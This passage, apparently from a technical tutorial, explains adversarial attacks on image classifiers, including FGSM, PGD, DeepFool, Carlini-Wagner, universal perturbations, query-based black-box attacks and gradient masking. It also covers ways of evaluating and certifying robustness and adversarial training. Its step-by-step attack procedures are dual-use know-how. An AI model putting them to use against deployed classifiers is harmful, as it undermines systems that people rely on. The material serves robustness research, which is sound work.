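They named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute g. The attacker then usually clips the result so that every value stays between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

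In the paper's best-known illustration, a perturbation with epsilon = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph of a panda. On that network's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store, and the altered picture looks the same as the original.

Measurements on whole test sets are more informative. Goodfellow and colleagues used epsilon = 0.25 on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white and people can still read the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the perturbations moved most digits well past the boundary between classes. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, with a lower average confidence of 79.3%. For logistic regression,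 a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. One such model, which separated 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so one long step in the direction that was best at the start can fail. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tested whether FGSM could make a model predict a randomly chosen wrong label, using whatever epsilon worked. FGSM succeeded on only 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs, while a version that took many small steps succeeded on 100% and 99%. FGSM is still useful when speed matters more than strength, such as in a first check of a model or when generating examples during training, but a low error rate under FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness.

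### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice when the budget is fixed. Despite the name, an untargeted attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. In l_infinity the procedure is as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and change every value by a step size alpha, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
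3. Project the result back into the allowed set, by clipping each value to within epsilon of the original and to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and keep the best point found.
5. Restart from other random points. The attack succeeds on the image if any run changes the label.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale may change to anything from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the step size is 2. If its gradient stays positive, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection returns to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back to 106. FGSM would have taken a single step from 100 to 108. Under an l_2 constraint, the attacker steps along g/‖g‖₂ and, if r has become longer than epsilon, shrinks it to length epsilon.

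Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the FGSM step starting from the original image, and called this the "basic iterative method". *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes PGD as essentially the same method with the search restarted from many points in the ball. The restarts are useful because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and a method that only climbs could stop at a low one.

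Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90° as seen from the original image. Yet for any one image the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

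The experiment supports the conjecture for the networks and images tested, but it cannot rule out a narrow, high peak that no run reached. Similar losses also do not guarantee the same outcome, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes when an image lies near a boundary between classes. The results for two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD show this effect.

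| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, budget 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The MNIST network has an error rate of 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack in the table. The step size on MNIST was 0.01, so a pixel needs 60 steps to cross the ball from one side to the other. A pixel that randomly starts too far from an edge cannot reach it in 40 steps, which may partly explain why the attack is stronger with 100.

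### The shortest perturbation: DeepFool

PGD answers whether a model fails within a given budget. To find out how far an image lies from the nearest mistake, researchers use methods that minimise the perturbation itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes and score s(x) = w · x + b, whose sign decides the class. The boundary is the flat surface on which s = 0. The shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it:

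r = −s(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this perturbation is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Suppose the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 gives an image a score of 0.5. Then ‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.554 and the distance to the boundary is about 0.90. Each value has to change by about 0.016, or 4.2 grey levels, so a change of 8/255 per value would be nearly twice as large as necessary.

A deep network has curved boundaries and usually more than two classes, so DeepFool linearises every class score around the current point. For each class k other than the original one, it computes the difference d_k between the two scores and the difference v_k between their gradients. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |d_k| / ‖v_k‖₂. DeepFool moves to the nearest of these linearised boundaries, linearises again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Because the search tends to end exactly on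 the boundary, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across it. For another l_p norm, the dual norm replaces the l_2 norm in the distance, as in the first-order step.

For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's l_2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because FGSM is not designed for the l_2 norm and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same epsilon. That epsilon was large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so some images received a larger perturbation than they needed. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer because both methods minimise the l_2 norm for each image. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found perturbations of nearly the same size (2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for L-BFGS), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than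 50.

DeepFool is useful for quickly estimating how far many images are from a decision boundary. The attacker cannot choose the wrong label, so the method does not work for targeted attacks. It is also not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point.

### Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed in 2013, which is to reach a chosen label t with the smallest change. They also turned the condition on the label into a penalty, but they replaced the cross-entropy with a margin between scores:

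minimise ‖r‖₂² + c × h(x + r), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

h(x′) = max(largest score among the other classes − z_t, −kappa)

The scores are the outputs before the softmax. With kappa = 0, the penalty h reaches zero as soon as t has the highest score, and from then on the search only shortens r. With a larger kappa, h reaches zero only when t's score exceeds every other score by at least kappa.

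Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the choice mattered a great deal. One that worked poorly was the amount by which the probability of t falls short of 0.5. When that probability is close to zero, as it normally is at the start, small changes to the image barely affect it, so the search needs a c of about one million on average to make progress. Once the probability begins to rise, the same c makes the penalty far outweigh the length of r, and the search moves quickly towards the label without keeping r short. With this penalty, the search reached a randomly chosen label for 55% to 71% of MNIST digits, depending on how it kept pixel values in range. With the score margin, it succeeded on all of them.

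The constant c now weights the label rather than the distance, so it has the opposite effect from the constant in the 2013 formulation. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were then longer than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works, using binary search over 20 values for the best result. For each value it runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size to each variable.

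They write each value of the altered image as (tanh(w_i) + 1)/2 and optimise w_i. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, each value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. They also start from several random points near the image to reduce the chance of stopping in a poor local minimum. At the end they round the pixels to whole grey levels. Rounding can undo some of the perturbations because they are so small, so when an attack fails after rounding, they search for changes to single pixels that make it work again.

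The other norms require changes to the method. The l_infinity norm penalises only the largest entry of r, so a gradient method tends to shrink one entry while another grows, then swap them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds with all entries below it. For l_0, they run the l_2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freeze the pixel whose change contributed least. They stop when the attack fails. The pixels that were free to change in the last successful run are a small set that is enough to fool the network.

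On ImageNet photographs, their l_2 attack needed perturbations with an average length of 0.32 to cause any error, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The l_0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels out of 89,401. The largest change that the l_infinity attack made to any value averaged 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, even when the target was the label that the network considered least likely. The l_2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier l_2 attacks, though never more than a few minutes per image. It suits targeted attacks and careful measurements on a limited number of images, but is a poor choice for generating millions of examples.

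### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for a single vector v of limited size that changes the label of most images when added to them. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image whose label v does not yet change, it uses DeepFool to find the shortest addition that would carry the perturbed image across a decision boundary, adds it to v, and projects v back into the ball of allowed perturbations. It repeats the passes until v changes the labels of the desired share of the set.

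"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute one perturbation per network, with an l_infinity budget of 10 grey levels. On 50,000 other images, these perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked. With only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30% of labels. These figures are not error rates, because they include changed labels on images the network had already misclassified. The budget is two and a half times the 4/255 now usual for ImageNet.

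A universal perturbation made for one network often works on others. The one made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by the other five networks, and the one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. Images whose labels changed tended to receive one of a few dominant labels, possibly because these labels occupy large regions of the image space. Presenting the training images in a different order produced a quite different perturbation that also worked.

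An attacker can do all the computation beforehand, then fool the network on a new image by adding the perturbation to it, without access to the model.

### Searching without the gradient

A black-box attacker can attack a substitute model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target. Success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when the gradients came from the network itself, to 64.2% when they came from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a network with the same design but ordinary training.

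Attackers can improve transfer by making the substitute misclassify the image by a wide margin, which Carlini and Wagner do by using a larger kappa. Another approach is to attack several substitutes at once. According to Papernot and colleagues, the winning method in both attack competitions at NIPS 2017 combined this with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next.

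The other solution is to query the target. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate a derivative by making a small change and seeing how the loss responds. Changing the values of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time would take over 3,000 queries for a single gradient. A method called SPSA saves queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction u and comparing the loss on both sides:

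estimate of g = u × (loss(x + δu) − loss(x − δu)) / 2δ, where every entry of u is +1 or −1

One such estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages several. The attacker can also do without gradients altogether by proposing random changes and keeping those that raise the loss. Square Attack works this way, and Croce and Hein (2020) allow it 5,000 queries per image in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Query methods are slower than white-box attacks but can succeed where a model's gradients are useless.

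### Recognising a failed search

When a search finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the allowed perturbation size or the search was too weak. The result looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine how the loss changed during the search.

The simplest fault in a search is stopping after too few steps. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) mention two published defences whose designers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. To detect this fault, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss found so far after every step. If it has changed by 1% or more of its total range during the last ten steps, the search was still making progress and should continue.

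A flat loss curve is not enough to show that the search has worked, because a badly chosen step size can also flatten it. The search cannot cross the ball in the iterations available if the steps are too small, and it jumps over the peaks if they are too large. For instance, when the step size alpha is twice epsilon, any l_infinity step against a pixel's current displacement moves the pixel to the opposite edge of the ball. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off below the highest attainable loss, whichever step size they chose.

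Croce and Hein's remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice epsilon and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found. The user only has to choose the number of steps. In the same paper, they combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing defences.

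A saturated loss is harder to notice, because the computation appears to run normally. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 200 does not move the boundaries between the classes. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship", the network still predicts "cat", but the probability of "dog" falls from 0.245 to about 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero and the probability of "cat" to one. The derivatives of the cross-entropy, p − 1 for the correct class and p for the others, are then all zero. The input gradient is therefore also zero, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

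Defensive distillation is a training method whose designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the scores roughly 80 times larger, which caused L-BFGS and other attacks that used the softmax output to fail. Their own attacks used the score margin instead and succeeded on every image.

The margin is not immune to scaling either, since extreme scores could still upset the arithmetic. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between scores:

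−(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the rescaled margin is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 when the scores are multiplied by 200. Croce and Hein compared losses and step-size rules on 43 models trained for l_infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, and the best version of ordinary PGD reduced it to 54.84%. With the rescaled margin, they reduced it to 48.53% and 50.47%. On these models, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

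Software can also discard a successful result. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. Keeping the best point fixes this with almost no extra computation. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, suggests that such faults are common. It reports problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that the same attack can perform very differently in different libraries.

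One way to check almost any attack is to remove the budget. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn the image into a picture of something else, so adversarial examples certainly exist. Mądry and colleagues point out that an l_infinity budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label them all correctly. If an attack still fails with an unlimited budget, the search is at fault, and its failures at smaller budgets are not evidence that the model is robust.

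## Measuring robustness and checking the measurement

Nobody can try every perturbation within the budget, so researchers can only estimate a model's robust accuracy. An attack that changes the prediction proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because someone may later discover a stronger attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Some images without a certificate may be robust too, so the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound.

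### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 unaltered test images, for a clean accuracy of 94%. Attack A changes the label of 200 of the other 940 images, and attack B changes the label of 190, including 150 that attack A also changes. The model fails on an image if either attack succeeds, so it fails on 240 of the 940. A proof method certifies 420 of the remaining 700.

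| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 60 |
| Correct, but at least one attack succeeded | 240 |
| Correct, with neither a successful attack nor a certificate | 280 |
| Correct and certified | 420 |

The true robust accuracy on these images is between 42% and 70%, and the 280 undecided images account for the gap. A better attack that breaks 50 of them would lower the upper bound to 65%, and a better proof that shows another 30 are robust would raise the lower bound to 45%.

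Reporting only attack A would give a robust accuracy of 74%, which the available evidence shows is at least four points too high. A certificate proves that a model's prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong, so certified images among the 60 misclassified ones do not count. The 95% margin of sampling error around 70% is about 2.8 points for a random sample of 1,000 images and about 0.9 points for 10,000.

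*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of attack matters. On the same 1,000 ImageNet images, AutoAttack gave eleven robust classifiers accuracies 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than PGD with 100 steps did. It also reversed the order of one pair of models, which scored 48.4% and 46.0% under PGD but 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack. The difference under AutoAttack is only seven images, too few to call either model more robust, but the result removes the evidence for the first model's lead.

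### Certifying with a bound on the slope

One way to certify an image is to show that the scores cannot change fast enough for another class to overtake the correct one. Let q(x) be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let L be a bound on how much q can change per unit of l_2 distance. Then

q(x + r) ≥ q(x) − L‖r‖₂

and the margin stays positive for every perturbation shorter than q(x)/L. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, credit this link to Tsuzuku and colleagues. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, and with L = 2 the certified radius is 0.5, the usual l_2 budget for CIFAR-10.

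For a linear classifier with two classes, the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, as in DeepFool. For a deep network, L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, so the certified radius is often far smaller than the true distance. With the 2013 bound of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about one millionth. Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), so no known method does it efficiently in general. Some designers instead build networks whose layers guarantee a small L. These networks are less accurate on clean inputs, and the method cannot certify an ordinary, already-trained network.

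A robustness radius calculated from a Lipschitz constant L is certified only if L is a proven bound. Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to training images and penalise the network when its internal representation changes by more than a chosen L allows. On MNIST, their best combination was about 52.9% accurate under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. But random noise can miss the directions in which the representation changes fastest, and Khan and colleagues describe their result as empirical, not certified.

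Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input and use it to detect and reject adversarial examples. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those examples. False alarms are a serious problem. At an l_2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% when the network had been adversarially trained.

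### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the need for L. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its label stays the same for every perturbation with an l_2 length below

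R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label under the noise, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the defender can use the simpler and more cautious radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The simpler radius comes from considering the worst case. Perturbing the image by r moves the centre of the noise by r. The most common label loses the most probability when the noisy images that receive it are those on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to r, and the centre moves towards the other side. Its probability then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖₂/σ), which equals one half when ‖r‖₂ = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). For any shorter perturbation, the label keeps more than half the probability, so no other label can overtake it.

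With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A radius of 0.5 requires p_A = 0.977. Doubling σ lowers the required p_A to 0.841, but the noisier copies are harder to classify.

The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933. At σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.38. With 1,000 agreeing copies, the radius rises to 0.62. According to Zhang and colleagues, a prediction takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network, which they consider too slow for real-time use.

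The guarantee is also for l_2 perturbations. Covering the usual l_infinity budget for CIFAR-10 takes an l_2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 would require p_A to be about 0.9997. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

### Gradient masking

Because certificates cover so little at these budgets, most published robustness figures come from attacks. These figures are too high whenever an attack fails for a reason other than robustness. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker but adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient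 masking, which had three different causes.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classification to remove small perturbations. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero too. Athalye and colleagues run the image through the rounding step as usual, but when they work backwards with the chain rule, they treat rounding as if it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. More generally, they replace a layer that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. Using the approximation on both passes made the attack much weaker, and against one defence it did not work at all.

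**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly transform the image or randomise the network. A gradient from one random draw may not help against the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. If each of 100 passes halves the derivative, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ by the chain rule. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would not change, and searching over z.

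These methods reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy within the budgets they were claimed to resist. They reduced two more to 5% and 9%, and the last, on MNIST, to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the seven designs also included. The two defences without gradient masking were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

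Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that anyone can look for. Each is something that should not happen if the white-box attack works properly.

| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | The iterated attack has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows |
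| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget | A free choice of pixels always allows a wrong answer |
| A larger budget does not help the attack | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | A useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |

This list of symptoms may be incomplete, so a defence that shows none of them can still be masking its gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of the screening and uses a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between white-box and black-box results.

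### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Most researchers recommend testing a defence with an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for that defence, knowing how it works. Doing this well is difficult. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that the work cannot be automated. Athalye and colleagues note that defending is harder than attacking, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Designers also have little incentive to persist in attacking their own work.

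Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that its results would not depend on the evaluator's skill or persistence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the ordinary loss inside the ball | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted margin | Aims at nine wrong labels in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
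| FAB, targeted | Looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches each of nine labels | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

The denominator of the rescaled margin is the highest score minus the third-highest. If the second attack targeted the class with the third-highest score, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would be −1 for every nearby image. For this attack, Croce and Hein therefore subtract the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores in the denominator, so that the loss changes with the image. For scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with the third class as the target, the loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0.5) ≈ −0.86.

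Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, 49 of these always gave the same output for the same input, and the measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight of those. AutoAttack's settings were the same for every classifier, so the original evaluations must have missed perturbations that a standard search could find. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

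### The RobustBench rankings

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020 it listed three defences with a clean accuracy of 89% to 94% and a robust accuracy below 0.3%, two of them from major conferences. By contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. They had measured 45.8% in 2017 with 20 steps of PGD, so three years of better attacks had lowered the figure by less than two points.

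The leaderboard accepts only models that a standard attack can test fairly. They must have usable gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions roughly match the three causes of masking. The leaderboard's founders worried that designers would tune defences to AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites adaptive evaluations, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated robustness.

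Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the standings in July 2026.

| Dataset and budget | Models listed | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 has images similar to CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies networks after training. The best CIFAR-10 score in the l_infinity ranking was 65.87% in late 2020 and rose by less than ten points over about the next four years. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The standstill since then may reflect a lack of new entries as much as a lack of progress.

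Many researchers have moved on to language models, whose robustness is even harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that weak evaluations already slowed progress on small image perturbations, and that the newer problems are less clearly defined. An evaluator testing an image classifier checks for a wrong label inside a fixed ball, but one testing a language model must first decide which prompts the attacker may write and which replies count as harmful. Evaluators who decide differently cannot compare their results.

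### Checking a claim from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than that of any model on RobustBench. They used no adversarial training, and estimate that their model took 358 times less computation to train than a leading adversarially trained model. Their network replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours towards agreement over several updates. Before learning the labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the oscillators start in random states, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which contains only two forms of Auto-PGD, and averaged over 20 draws. They do not present their score as directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

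They also ran several further tests, on a model with a clean accuracy of 86.81%.

| Check | Accuracy | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps | 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51%, 76.10% | Still falling slightly |
| Square Attack | 81.81% | Weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected |
| Perturbations made on a ResNet-50, l_infinity | 70.59% | Stronger than the white-box attacks |
| Perturbations made on a ResNet-50, l_2 budget 0.5 | 78.52%, against 82.11% under white-box PGD | Stronger than the white-box attack |
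| One-step attack | Not reported | Open |
| Huge budget | Not reported | Open |

The transfer results are a clear sign of gradient masking. In l_infinity, an attacker who had never seen the network did about six points better than white-box attackers, who knew all its weights. That gap would fall below *Auto-ART*'s threshold of 0.15, if the threshold refers to a difference in accuracy, but a white-box attack should not do worse by any margin. In the same kind of test on the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, transferred perturbations did far less damage than white-box PGD.

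Habibi and colleagues themselves describe a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a typical sign of masking, and they cite the Square Attack result as evidence against masking. They acknowledge that the l_infinity transfer result is lower than their headline figure and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. But robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, so it is at most 70.59% for this model, based on their data. Counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeded on it would probably lower this bound further.

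Predictive pretraining raised the oscillator network's accuracy under the white-box attack from 64.98% to 76.63%, but under the l_infinity transfer attack only from 67.05% to 70.59%. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from weaker white-box attacks instead of greater robustness.

Two further experiments would require few resources. The first would start PGD from the transferred perturbations to test whether the white-box search can improve on them. The second would run the full version of AutoAttack on a variant of the network with fixed starting states, which is possible because this variant gives the same output every time. Habibi and colleagues report 76.81% robust accuracy for it under the same two-attack protocol. The oscillator network may well have some real resistance, since an ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 0.31% under the same white-box attack, but the evidence does not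 support a robust accuracy of 76.63%.

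## Training a model to resist perturbations, and what it costs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018, and the only two without gradient masking were forms of adversarial training. This method finds perturbations that fool the current model and trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. The leading models on RobustBench still use it. Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, benefits from much more data and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

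### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues found their training perturbations with L-BFGS, which was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM takes only one extra pass through the network, so Goodfellow and colleagues could recompute the perturbations as the network changed. Their training objective gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version.

For logistic regression, one can write down exactly what training on FGSM examples does. With labels y of +1 and −1, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w · x + b) is the margin. The worst l_infinity perturbation lowers m by epsilon × ‖w‖₁, so the loss on the altered image is

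ln(1 + exp(epsilon × ‖w‖₁ − m))

This resembles l_1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the ‖w‖₁ term is inside the loss function, so its influence fades once the margin is large, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to penalize the weights however large the margin is. On MNIST, maxout networks trained well on perturbations with epsilon = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the error on the training images above 5%.

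Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% error over five runs with adversarial training and had 1.14% error without it. Adversarial training also lowered error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left that error at 86% to 90%, which is expected if random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

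The 17.9% only measures resistance to the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and found that it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples, 90.3% of clean images and none of the images altered with PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself, an effect called label leaking.

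### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted, which is a low loss for every perturbation in the ball. With θ for the network's weights, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖_∞ ≤ epsilon ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacker's results. In practice, training repeats the following loop:

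1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Start at a random point in the ball around each image and run PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, the attack in step 2 took seven steps of two grey levels each within a budget of eight. For MNIST, it took 40 steps of 0.01 each within a budget of 0.3. Restarting the attack within a batch is unnecessary, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

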